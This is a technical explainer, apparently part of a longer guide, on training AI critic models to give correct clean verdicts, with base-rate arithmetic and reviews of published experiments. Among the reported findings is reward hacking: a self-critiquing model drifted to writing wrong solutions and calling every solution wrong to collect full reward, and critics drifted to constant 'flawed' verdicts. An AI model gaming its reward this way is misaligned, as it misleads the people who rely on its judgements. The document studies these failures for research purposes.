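The last column is calculated from the recall, precision and share of useful comments that Pereira and colleagues report. By the same calculation, the Reflexion reviewer added about 16 noise comments for each additional bug it found with GPT-5.2, and about 35 with GPT-5 mini. The researchers suggest that the smaller model may be unable to disagree when a prompt implies there is more to find.

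The second pass may not explain the whole difference, because the first-pass prompts also differed. Every pull request contained a known bug, so the experiment couldn't measure the false alarm rate on clean code. The pressure to keep searching is probably more harmful there, because it can only add false alarms.

When a model writes the training targets, a developer who uses a prompt like this one will get few clean verdicts, even on clean outputs. To make the second pass more neutral, the developer can ask the model to recheck both its objections and the code it accepted, and tell it that it may leave the review unchanged.

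### Why "no issues" alone teaches little

The simplest training target for a clean output is a fixed short sentence, such as "no significant issues". This trains the critic to write the sentence, but not to do the checking that should come before it. If the critiques of flawed outputs are long and specific, the critic also learns that detailed analysis always ends in an objection. Once it starts to examine a step closely, it is likely to report an error, because every close examination in its training data did.

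A step-by-step check avoids this. The critic practises explaining why a step is right ten times on a clean ten-step solution, and six times on a solution whose first error is in step seven, before it objects. *Critic-CoT* describes how to build such critiques without human annotation.

The check in a training target has to include steps that could reveal an error, such as repeating a calculation or testing whether a theorem's conditions hold. If the target only repeats "this step is correct" ten times, the critic learns no more from it than from a single sentence saying that no flaw exists.

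### Separate prompts for correct and incorrect solutions

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to train reasoning models to check their own solutions and revise only the wrong ones, so they had a strong model write critiques that judged solutions either correct or incorrect. At first, a model with 7 billion parameters gave no informative critiques of solutions to competition problems, and one with 32 billion gave them in 8.5% of cases.

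The team built the training data in four steps:

1. A strong model solved a problem, and a program compared its final answer with the known one.
2. The strong model wrote a critique using one of two prompts. In one, the researchers told it that the solution was correct, and in the other that it was incorrect. Both prompts required an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a one-word judgement, and both prohibited any mention of having been told the verdict.
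3. If the solution was wrong, the strong model revised it with the help of the critique. The team kept the example only if the new answer was right.
4. If the solution was correct, the team kept the critique and added a fixed passage in which the model notes that it already has the right answer and repeats it.

The ban in the second step is necessary because the trained critic won't be given the verdict in advance. The analysis in its training examples therefore has to lead to the verdict.

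Xu and colleagues trained on 1,730 examples, including both critiques and ordinary solutions. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 51.1% to 61.9% for the smaller model and from 64.3% to 75.4% for the larger one. Models trained on the same problems without critiques reached only 53.9% and 71.6%. The critiques helped the models reach right answers, but the researchers don't report how often the models rejected correct solutions. Such mistakes may not lower final accuracy, because a model that rejects its own correct answer may work through the problem again and reach the same one.

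The method's clean verdicts also have weaknesses. The third step tests whether a critique of a wrong solution is useful, but critiques of correct solutions face no similar test. A solution also counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, so the strong model may be told that a solution with a false step is correct and invent a justification for that step. A developer can reduce this risk by using only solutions whose steps someone has checked. A developer can also have a model write the critique without knowing the verdict and keep it only if it reaches the right one, but this loses the clean solutions that models tend to reject.

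The template should also allow the suggestions section to be empty. A critic that has to suggest improvements to a flawless solution will produce nitpicks, and training on those nitpicks teaches it to nitpick every time.

### A critic that sees a reference solution

The model that writes the targets may approve incorrect work. *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic (2025)* gives an example in which a model that saw only the problem and an incorrect solution approved the solution, and calls this behavior rubber-stamping. A clean verdict from such a model is a poor training target, because the model might have given the same verdict to a flawed solution.

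A "contrastive critic" first studies a reference solution to identify the key concepts and strategy, then examines the solution under review step by step. A further check keeps only the critiques that lead to a successful correction. The reference solution is available only while the training data is being made, so the trained critic has to work without it.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the same paper, reports that training improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's corrections by 10.0% and its F1 score for identifying errors by 19.0%. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.48. Neither figure shows whether the critic raised fewer false alarms, missed fewer flaws or both.

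A reference solution can also cause false alarms if the critic treats every departure from it as an error. Kong and colleagues guard against this by telling the critic in their prompt that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution, and not to penalise a proof merely for using different lemmas or a different order of steps.

### A worked pair

The example below shows two solutions to the same problem and a target critique for each. The problem is to count the multiples of 4 between 10 and 50, and the standard is "no significant issue".

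| | Clean version | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Solution, step 1 | The first is 12 and the last is 48. | The first is 12 and the last is 48. |
| Solution, step 2 | They are 4 apart, so there are (48 − 12) / 4 + 1 = 10. | They are 4 apart, so there are (48 − 12) / 4 = 9. |
| Solution, step 3 | The answer is 10. | The answer is 9. |
| Critique of step 1 | 8 is too small and 52 is too large, so both ends are right. The solution doesn't say whether "between" includes 10 and 50, but neither is a multiple of 4. | 8 is too small and 52 is too large, so both ends are right. The solution doesn't say whether "between" includes 10 and 50, but neither is a multiple of 4. |
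| Critique of step 2 | 36 / 4 = 9 gives the number of gaps. Nine gaps separate ten numbers, so adding 1 is right. | 36 / 4 = 9 gives the number of gaps. Nine gaps separate ten numbers, so the count is one too low. |
| Critique of step 3 | This repeats the result of step 2. | This repeats the result of step 2 and adds no new mistake. |
| Errors | None | Step 2 counts the gaps instead of the numbers. Add 1. |
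| Verdict | No significant issues | Flawed |

The critic makes the same calculation in both critiques, and the verdict depends on whether the solution matches the result. The critiques are about equally long, so length doesn't predict an objection. A careless critic might object to the "+ 1" in the clean version, so the target explains why it belongs there.

The remark about "between" is a nitpick. Both critiques mention it while checking step 1 but don't list it as an error, because it doesn't affect the answer. If the standard were "no error of any kind", the developer would have to list it, and the clean version would count as flawed.

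Step 3 of the flawed version gives the wrong answer, but only because step 2 does. Listing it as a second error would teach the critic to report one mistake twice.

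## Choosing the share of clean examples

Once a developer has clean outputs with a target critique for each, they decide how many to mix with the flawed ones. The critic learns from the mix how common flaws are as well as what they look like. If flaws are more common in the training data than in use, the critic will object too often.

### The base rate that a critic learns

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in its examples. If 75% of the training outputs are flawed and nothing in a particular output helps the critic decide, its best prediction is a 75% chance of a flaw. Evidence in an output moves the prediction up or down from there.

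Bayes' rule says how far. It works with odds, which are the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3. Let *L* be how many times more common a piece of evidence is in flawed outputs than in clean ones. The odds of a flaw given the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by *L*. If a share *t* of the training outputs and a share *b* of the outputs in use are flawed, then:

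- the critic's stated odds are *t* / (1 − *t*) × *L*
- the correct odds in use are *b* / (1 − *b*) × *L*

*L* is the same in both lines, so dividing one by the other removes it:

correct odds = stated odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] / [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

Suppose a developer trains a critic on data in which 50% of outputs are flawed, then uses it where 10% are. The critic gives an output a 70% chance of having a flaw, which is accurate for the training data but too high in use, where flaws are rarer. A 70% chance is odds of 2.33. The overall odds of a flaw are 1 in training and 1/9 in use, so the correct odds for this output are 2.33 / 9 = 0.26, or a probability of about 21%.

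The table applies the correction to a critic trained on half flawed and half clean outputs.

| Chance of a flaw that the critic states | Correct chance if 30% of outputs in use are flawed | if 10% are | if 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 67% |

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) is the classical source for this correction. It shows how to adjust a trained classifier's outputs to the real share of each class without retraining it. Its example of the problem is the case-control study, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, so the data don't show how common the disease is.

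The correction assumes that only the shares of clean and flawed outputs differ between training and use, and that outputs of each kind otherwise resemble those in training. Training a critic on planted bugs and then using it on natural mistakes breaks this assumption, and no adjustment for the base rate will fix that.

### Misses traded for false alarms

Suppose that when a critic checks a solution, it finds an apparent error, a possible error it can't confirm or rule out, or nothing wrong.

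| Result of the check | Share of flawed solutions | Share of clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 60% | 5% |
| Unresolved doubt | 30% | 25% |
| Nothing wrong | 10% | 70% |

The critic objects whenever it estimates the chance of a flaw to be above 50%. The next table shows how it behaves after training on three mixes of clean and flawed examples. The last column gives its objection rate when 10% of outputs are flawed.

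| Flawed share of training data | Stated chance after an apparent error | after a doubt | after finding nothing | Recall | False alarm rate | Objection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 12% | 2% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 55% | 13% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The critic's checks are equally informative in every row. The share of clean examples only changes which check results lead to an objection, so a larger share reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the last row, the critic objects to every solution, even those that pass its checks, because more than half of the training solutions that passed were flawed.

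On 1,000 outputs of which 100 are flawed, the critic trained on balanced data makes 280 mistakes (10 misses and 270 false alarms). The one trained on data with 10% flawed outputs makes 85 (40 misses and 45 false alarms). But applying the correction to the balanced critic's probabilities gives exactly the numbers in the first row. So in principle, a developer who can read a probability from the critic loses nothing by training on balanced data and correcting afterwards.

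Some critics sample their verdict according to its probability instead of always giving the more likely one. On outputs like its training data, a well-fitted critic of this kind objects to the same share of outputs as were flawed in training. With balanced data, the critic in the example would object to 73% of flawed solutions and 27% of clean ones, or 50% overall.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a theorem on how to change the share of one class in the training data so that a classifier makes the best decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. For a critic, quadrupling the number of clean examples has the same effect as requiring an 80% chance of a flaw before objecting, instead of 50%. Elkan also argued that changing the balance of classes has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

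This arithmetic applies to reweighting examples the developer already has. New clean examples can also improve the critic's checks by giving it information that copies of old ones don't, such as an unusual proof method that works or a strange-looking line of code that is correct.

### How rewards lead to a constant verdict

Reinforcement learning makes the effect of an imbalance worse. If 75% of the training examples are flawed, a fine-tuned critic that can't tell whether an output is flawed will still call about a quarter of outputs clean when its verdicts are sampled from its predicted probabilities. Reinforcement learning pushes such a critic towards always answering "flawed", because that verdict has the higher expected reward.

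Suppose the critic earns one point for each correct verdict. Its average reward is its accuracy on flawed examples times their share of the data, plus its accuracy on clean ones times their share. With 75% flawed examples, a critic that is right about 70% of flawed outputs and 70% of clean ones earns 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.70, while a critic that always says "flawed" earns 0.75. On balanced data, the 70%-accurate critic would still earn 0.70, but the one that always says "flawed" would earn only 0.50.

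The constant verdict scores higher because the critic's evidence is too weak to outweigh the base rate. If the critic relied on that evidence, it would call 400 of every 1,000 outputs clean, and 225 of those (56%) would be flawed.

The same imbalance is less dangerous for a better critic. The critic in the previous example found nothing wrong with 70% of clean solutions and only 10% of flawed ones. It would earn 0.85 by accepting those solutions and objecting to the rest. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, while the critic is still poor at checking.

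A critic that almost always reports a flaw may not recover later in training. GRPO, a common training method, has the critic write several critiques of the same output and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every critique says "flawed", they all earn the same reward and the critic learns nothing from them. Suppose a critic has only a 1% chance of giving a clean output a clean verdict. About 85% of groups of 16 critiques would contain no clean verdict, so training would rarely have one to reinforce.

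### Equal sampling in Mirror-Critique

Mirror-Critique, the method that *Critique to Verify* introduces, shows this drift. Its critics are 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, an open model for mathematics. Before training, they produced almost no usable critiques and sometimes just repeated the prompt or the solution.

The training had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a model to solve problems from a collection called OpenR1-45K and kept the solutions it wrote along the way.
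2. A small general-purpose model compared each solution with a correct one and wrote a step-by-step critique ending in "True" or "False". The prompt told it not to mention the correct solution.
3. The researchers kept the critiques whose verdict was right and fine-tuned the critic on them. They used about 170,000 training examples for the smaller critic and 116,000 for the larger one.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, which gave the critic a reward only if its verdict matched the correctness of the final answer.

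The critiques that passed the filter in step 3 often contained more "False" verdicts than "True" ones. The drift towards "False" appeared when the researchers ran step 4 on data with about 75% incorrect solutions. The drift went away when the data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the larger critic's reward and its F1 score on the training data rose gradually.

The researchers also limited step 4 to problems the solver got right less than 60% of the time, so that the critic would focus more on correct solutions in the minority. This may help keep the critic from treating difficulty as a sign of a flaw.

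The paper graphs the drift in the critic's predictions, but it doesn't report a false alarm rate before or after the repair. Its main results are about how well the critic helps choose among 16 solutions to the same problem. With the smaller solver, the most common answer was right 55.7% of the time, and weighting the votes by the critic's verdicts raised this to 58.2%. With the larger solver, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.0%. A critic could produce such gains despite many false alarms, as long as it objected even more often to wrong solutions.

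### Sampling against reweighting

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, compared ways of dealing with an imbalance between clean and flawed examples. They trained one model to solve mathematics problems and judge its own solutions at the same time. The model's mistakes supplied the flawed examples, so the share of flawed examples depended on how well it solved the problems.

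Their analysis assumes that, over a few training steps, any accuracy the critic gains on one kind of solution is lost on the other. If the critic earns one point per correct verdict, each percentage point of accuracy moved from clean to flawed solutions changes the average reward by the flawed share minus the clean share. Early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of its solutions were correct, so each point moved raised the average reward by 0.8 percentage points. Late in training, about 45% were correct and the gain was 0.1 percentage points. The incentive to answer "flawed" was therefore eight times stronger at the start, when the critic was weakest, and it never reversed.

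The researchers trained this model in three ways and tested its verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

| Solutions used for critique training | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy in solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random sample, with larger rewards for verdicts on the rarer kind | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| One right and one wrong solution per problem | 78.6% | 59.3% |

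The larger rewards in the second row exactly offset the imbalance, so always saying "right" and always saying "wrong" earn the same average reward. This helped, but balanced data did better, possibly because a random sample still contains few correct solutions early on, however much each one counts.

Besides balance, the third row also differs from the others in how the problems were selected. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped any problem where all five were right or all five were wrong. That removed the easiest and hardest problems and left pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so the critic couldn't use a problem's difficulty as a clue. The second row is therefore the cleaner test of balance, and it accounts for 2.5 of the 3.7 percentage points gained.

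Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the critic got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the earlier example with three possible check results, the checks are equally good after either kind of training, but the average of recall and the rate of correct clean verdicts is 80% after balanced training and 50% after training on 90% flawed data. Separate rates for right and wrong solutions would show how much of the gain came from a change in how readily the critic objects, but the comparison gives only overall accuracy.

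Pairing also reduces the amount of usable data, because each problem needs both a right and a wrong solution. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, five attempts would produce both for only 41% of problems. With a 45% chance, they would produce both for 93%. To make up for this, a developer can generate more solutions per problem early in training.

A model that critiques its own solutions can also change the base rate. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on critiques of its own fresh solutions, without rewarding it for solving problems. It drifted towards writing wrong solutions and calling every solution wrong, which earned the full reward. The critic did much better when the researchers prepared a balanced set of solutions in advance and kept it fixed. When they also rewarded the model for solving problems, fresh solutions worked better than fixed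 ones.

The experiments cover only mathematics and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but they are the most direct evidence here that balancing clean and flawed examples improves a critic's verdicts.

### Repeating scarce clean examples

A developer who has few clean outputs can repeat them in the training data. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEDGE* for a critic of images. The critic compares a generated image with its prompt, such as "four handbags", and either keeps the image or lists corrections for a second model to make. A false alarm can therefore ruin a correct image.

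The researchers generated 1,530 training images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly weak generator. An automatic object detector checked the objects in each image and their numbers, colours and positions. It found errors in 1,339 images and classed the other 191, or 12.5%, as clean. The researchers included each clean image three times, which raised the clean share to 573 of 1,912 examples, or 30%. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text.

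Tripling the clean examples by repeating them divides the odds of a flaw by three. If a critic trained on the original mix would give an image a 75% chance of having a flaw, a critic trained on the new mix should give it a 50% chance. But the critic may memorise some of the clean images, because it sees each one three times as often as each flawed image.

The researchers also set a limit on false alarms before training. They saved a version of the critic every 50 steps and tested it on 376 separate images. Among the versions that edited at most 10% of the correct images, they chose the one that most often listed exactly the right corrections for the flawed images.

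Exact diagnosis rose from 50.6% at step 50 to 68.2% at the last step, 717, but after step 400 the share of correct images that the critic edited climbed to 20%. The researchers attribute this rise to the training labels, 87.5% of which called for edits before the repetition. Because of the limit, the rule selected step 400, where exact diagnosis was 65.5%. A developer who looked only at flawed images would have chosen the last step and got more false alarms.

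The chosen version edited 4 of 40 correct images, which was at the limit. With so few images, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly have been from 4% to 23%. The final test was much larger, with 888 correct and 1,324 flawed images.

| Critic | Correct images edited | Flawed images edited | Flawed images with exactly the right corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reports one error | 7.3% | 52.7% | not measured |
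| Untrained, lists all errors | 22.0% | 91.4% | 33.3% |
| Trained, lists all errors | 6.5% | 89.0% | 70.8% |
| Fixed rule that ignores the image | 100% | 100% | 49.1% |

Training cut the rate of edits to images that were already correct from 22.0% to 6.5% and more than doubled the rate of exact diagnosis. Recall fell by only 2.4 points, so the critic became better at telling correct images from flawed ones rather than just trading false alarms for misses.

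The apparent size of the drop in false alarms depends on the baseline. When the untrained model could report only one error, it edited just 7.3% of correct images, but it also set aside 35% of the flawed images for review instead of deciding. Asking it for a full list of errors tripled the rate of edits to correct images. Training brought that rate back down and kept the full list's much higher recall.

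The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the clean images. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a critic without the repetition, and they ran the training only once. The improvement could come mostly from the labels or from the rule for choosing a version.

The last row of the table shows that tests using only flawed outputs can mislead. The rule in that row always gives the most common correction for the type of prompt, without using the image, so it never reports that an image is correct. It is still right on 49.1% of flawed images, compared with 33.3% for the untrained critic. On all images, including the correct ones, the rule is right 29.4% of the time, the untrained critic 51.0% and the trained critic 79.9%.

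Raising the same objection to every image also damages correct images in practice. In one test, the editing model received every image with a general instruction to make it match the prompt and leave it alone if it already did. This repaired 246 flawed images and broke 63 correct ones. Using the untrained critic that reports one error repaired 226 and broke only 23.

### A mixture tested on problem solving

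In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) varied the share of correct answers more systematically, but for a different purpose. A stronger model criticised a smaller model's answers and wrote improved ones. The researchers then trained the smaller model to produce the improved answer from the problem, its own answer and the critique. After training, the smaller model received only the problem and wrote no critiques.

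One experiment compared five training mixtures of 25,000 examples each, in which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25%, or 0% of the answers were correct. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was highest with the 50% mixture.

| Correct answers in the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.6% |
| 50% | 39.9% |
| 0% | 36.8% |

This result supports including both kinds of answer, since the model did worst when it saw only corrections of wrong answers. But it is weak evidence about the best share for a critic, because the test measured problem solving, and a mixture that is good for that may still produce a critic that raises many false alarms. The even mixture was only 1.3 points better than the all-correct one, and Kapusuzoglu and colleagues don't claim that it is best in general.

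The labels add some uncertainty because they come from the stronger model's critiques. If that model approved a wrong answer, the answer was labeled correct.

The researchers also had a language model grade 20,000 of the critiques. Critiques of incorrect answers were more specific and informative than critiques of correct ones. A developer who has a model write critiques of clean outputs should therefore check that the critiques are detailed enough before adding many of them.

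### When to match and when to balance

The best share of clean examples depends on the training method, whether the critic provides a probability, and how common flaws are in the work it will review.

1. **Estimate the base rate in use.** Take a random sample of the outputs that the critic will review and have people check them. If 20 of 200 are flawed, the estimate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 15%. For a critic trained on balanced data, a stated 70% then means a chance of somewhere between 14% and 29%.

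2. **Match the base rate for supervised fine-tuning if flaws are reasonably common and the rate is stable.** If 30% of outputs in use are flawed, 1,000 training examples in the same proportion still include 300 flawed ones, and the critic needs no correction. Matching is also the simpler choice if the critic gives only a verdict, because there is no probability to correct.

3. **Train on balanced data and correct afterwards if flaws are rare, very common or vary between uses.** At a base rate of 2%, a matched set of 1,000 examples would contain only 20 flawed outputs, too few to teach the critic many kinds of flaw. A balanced critic can also serve several groups of users, with a different correction for each.

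4. **Balance the data for reinforcement learning when each correct verdict earns the same reward.** Matching can fail in either direction. Where 2% of outputs are flawed, a critic that never objects earns 0.98 points per output, more than most real critics would. Different rewards for the two kinds of correct verdict can offset an imbalance, but in Yang and colleagues' comparison balanced data worked better.

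5. **Balance each kind of task separately.** Equal totals alone don't stop the critic from using difficulty as a clue. The correction should then use the base rate for each kind of task. If 5% of easy outputs and 40% of hard ones are flawed, a balanced critic's 70% becomes 11% on an easy task and 61% on a hard one.

If no one can label a sample from deployment, a developer can estimate the base rate of flaws from the critic's own probabilities with the iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues. It starts from the share of flawed examples in training, corrects every probability for the current estimate and takes the average as the next estimate. For the balanced critic in the three-result example, used where 10% of solutions are flawed, the first three averages are 32%, 22% and 17%, and further rounds approach 10%. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, so if the critic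 assigns overly high flaw probabilities to a new kind of clean output, the procedure will overestimate the base rate.

A critic that writes prose and ends with a verdict doesn't state a probability, but a developer can have it review the same output several times and use the share of reviews in which it objects. Mirror-Critique scores solutions this way, with 16 critiques each. If the critic was trained on balanced data and 10% of outputs in use are flawed, the share must be above 90% to justify acting on an objection, according to the table near the start of this section. With 16 critiques, that means at least 15 must object.

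That rule is reliable only if the share of objections tracks the real chance of a flaw. After reinforcement learning it often won't, because a critic rewarded for correct verdicts gets the most reward by always giving the more likely verdict. It might object in 16 of 16 reviews even though the chance of a flaw in its training data was only 60%. A developer should therefore check the shares against labelled outputs before correcting them.

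### Why the base rate drifts

A correction for how often outputs are flawed goes out of date when the models under review improve. Saunders and colleagues found that labellers could criticise fewer of the stronger models' summaries. If a critic trained on balanced data assigns an output a 90% chance of being flawed, the actual chance is 50% when 10% of outputs are flawed. When only 2% are flawed, it drops to about 16%, so precision falls if the developer keeps the old threshold.

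About 60% of the image critic's test images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were flawed, compared with 29% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. At the recall and false alarm rate in the table above, this difference alone would lower the critic's precision from 95% on the older generator's images to 85% on the newer one's. Its actual false alarm rate on the newer images may differ, but Agarwal and colleagues report only that its corrections broke 16 (1.0%) of the correct images and repaired 109 flawed ones.

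The share of flawed drafts can also change within a single task. Suppose 30% of a model's first drafts are flawed, the critic catches 80% of those, and the model fixes every flaw the critic catches without adding new ones. Then 6% of the revised drafts are flawed. If a balanced critic, trained on equal numbers of clean and flawed examples, gives a 70% chance of a flaw, the actual chance is 50% for a first draft but about 13% for a revised one. The critic's estimates therefore need a separate correction for the second review.

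Harder tasks push the rate of flawed outputs the other way. If users start giving a better model longer programs or more difficult proofs, the rate may stay the same or rise. A developer can't infer the new rate from the model's benchmark scores, so they have to label a fresh sample of its outputs after each major change.

As models improve, their flaws also become subtler, because the obvious mistakes tend to disappear first. This leaves the critic with weaker evidence for the flaws that remain. Correcting for a lower base rate makes the critic miss more of these flaws, because it then requires stronger evidence before reporting one. The remedy is to retrain the critic on the new model's own outputs, both flawed and clean.

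## Rewarding a correct clean verdict

In reinforcement learning, a critic learns to give clean verdicts only if they receive a higher reward than objections when the output is clean. A balanced set of examples can't make up for a reward without this difference. Some schemes give a false alarm the same reward as a clean verdict.

### One point for the right verdict

The simplest scheme gives the critic 1 point if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so on a clean output, a clean verdict earns 1 and a false alarm earns 0. Mirror-Critique used a reward of this kind.

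This treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which may not suit the people who use the critic. Suppose a false alarm takes a programmer ten minutes to dismiss, while a missed bug takes forty minutes to repair later. If *p* is the chance that an output has a flaw, objecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>false alarm</sub>, and a clean verdict has an expected cost of *p* × *c*<sub>miss</sub>. Objecting is cheaper when

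*p* > *c*<sub>false alarm</sub> / (*c*<sub>false alarm</sub> + *c*<sub>miss</sub>)

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed flaw, the critic should object whenever the chance of a flaw is above 0.2. With equal penalties the threshold is 0.5, and if the penalty for a false alarm is four times that for a miss, it is 0.8. These thresholds assume that correct verdicts carry no penalty and that the critic must either object or report no flaw. A critic that can also abstain needs a separate reward for doing so.

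If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, a developer can subtract 1 point for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. Awarding 1 point for a correct clean verdict and 4 for a caught flaw instead has the same effect, because only the difference in reward between the right and wrong verdicts on each kind of output matters.

The penalties also have to account for any difference in base rates between training and use. Suppose a developer trains the critic on balanced data for a setting where 10% of outputs are flawed. By the correction in the previous section, a 20% threshold for reporting a flaw in use corresponds to a 69% threshold in training. To set that threshold, the reward has to subtract 9 points for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. The false alarm penalty is larger, even though a miss is four times as bad for the user, because clean outputs are nine times as common as flawed ones in use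 but only equally common in training.

A reward for correct verdicts ignores the rest of the critique, so verdicts can improve without the critiques becoming much more useful. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, on critiques filtered for correct verdicts. Its verdict accuracy on solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model used the fine-tuned model's critiques to revise its solutions, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using its own critiques. The fine-tuned model often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its advice was vague.

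The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. The model solved only 14.4% of these problems on its first attempt. If the same share of the test solutions were correct, a critic that called all of them wrong would have been right 85.6% of the time.

### Paying for the revised answer

A developer who wants useful critiques can reward the critic based on the revised answers they lead to. A second model revises its answer using the critique, and a program checks whether the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* tested three rewards of this kind.

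| What the reward pays for | Right answer stays right | Right answer becomes wrong | Wrong answer becomes right | Wrong answer stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Improvement | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mainly correction | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the training rewards improvement, a clean verdict on a right answer scores zero at best, because there is nothing left to improve. If it rewards a correct final answer, the same verdict scores 1, but so does a false alarm that the answering model ignores. None of the three rewards depends directly on the critic's verdict, so a false alarm lowers the critic's reward only when it leads the answering model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

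The critic's best strategy therefore depends on the answering model. Let *g* be the chance that the answering model repairs a wrong answer after an objection, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. Assume that it leaves its answer alone after a clean verdict. When the reward pays for a correct final answer, an objection earns *pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) on average and a clean verdict earns 1 − *p*. Objecting is better when

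*p* > *s* / (*s* + *g*)

This is the earlier cost threshold, with *s* as the loss from a false alarm and *g* as the loss from a miss. Rewarding improvement gives the same threshold, because it only subtracts a point when the original answer was right, and the critic can't change whether it was. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer loses only 0.2 points, so the threshold falls to 0.2*s* / (0.2*s* + *g*).

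| Answering model | Repairs after an objection (*g*) | Spoils after a false alarm (*s*) | Threshold when paying for a correct final answer or improvement | Threshold when paying mainly for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores false alarms | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sometimes misled | 40% | 20% | 33% | 9% |
| Often misled, seldom makes repairs | 20% | 60% | 75% | 38% |

The critic can object to every answer without losing reward if the answering model ignores false alarms. When false alarms often mislead that model, the critic gets the most reward by leaving many probable flaws unreported.

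The experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. The researchers trained a critic with 3 billion parameters on the school math problems in GSM8K. Rewarding it for a correct final answer or for improvement made the answering model change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but did little to increase the number of wrong answers it corrected. The researchers call these critics too conservative. Rewarding the critic mainly for correction led the model to correct more wrong answers, but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers it changed to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

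The researchers had trained the answering model to follow critiques faithfully, which probably made false alarms more harmful and the first two critics more cautious about reporting flaws. If the answering model had been less likely to revise its answers after a critique, the same rewards could have produced critics that object too much.

### Rewarding the verdict first

*Critique-RL* addresses this problem by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets one point for a correct verdict and nothing for the revision. In the second, it gets one point if the final answer is right and another 0.2 if its verdict was right. Each stage also penalises the critic for drifting too far from the model it was at the start of that stage, so the second stage should preserve what the critic learnt in the first.

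In the second stage, a clean verdict on a right answer earns 1.2, and a false alarm that the answering model ignores earns 1. The critic now has a small incentive to avoid even harmless false alarms. For the answering model in the first row of the table above, the threshold rises from 0% to 25%.

The researchers compared this method with CTRL, an earlier method whose reward depends only on the revised answer. The table shows results for critics of two sizes on the competition problems in MATH.

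| Critic | 3B: final answers right | 3B: verdicts right | 7B: final answers right | 7B: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| *Critique-RL* | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Most of the advantage is in the verdicts, which were about 14 percentage points more accurate than CTRL's at both sizes. Final answers improved by only 2.5 and 4.5 points. A bad critic can also make final answers less accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, accuracy was 63.4% without a critic, 59.5% with the fine-tuned 7B critic, and 65.7% with the critic trained in two stages.

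The researchers also removed parts of the method from the smaller critic's training.

| Training | MATH: verdicts right | AQuA: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 82.8% | 69.9% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 66.5% |
| Both stages, but nothing in the second to protect the verdicts | 77.7% | 61.6% |

The critic in the last row gave less accurate verdicts than it did after the first stage alone. A critic can therefore lose the ability to recognise clean work if its later training rewards only revised answers. The researchers removed both the 0.2-point reward and the penalty for drifting at the same time, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

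The tables in the paper give only the overall accuracy of verdicts. The training curves on GSM8K are better evidence about false alarms, because they show that the first stage improves verdicts on both right and wrong answers.

### Paying for repairs only on flawed answers

Tang and colleagues combine the two signals differently. Their critic earns one point for a correct verdict on any solution. If it correctly calls a solution wrong, the answering model writes eight revisions, and the fraction that are correct is added to the critic's reward. For a correct solution, only the verdict counts, so a clean verdict earns 1 and a false alarm earns 0, even if the answering model ignores it.

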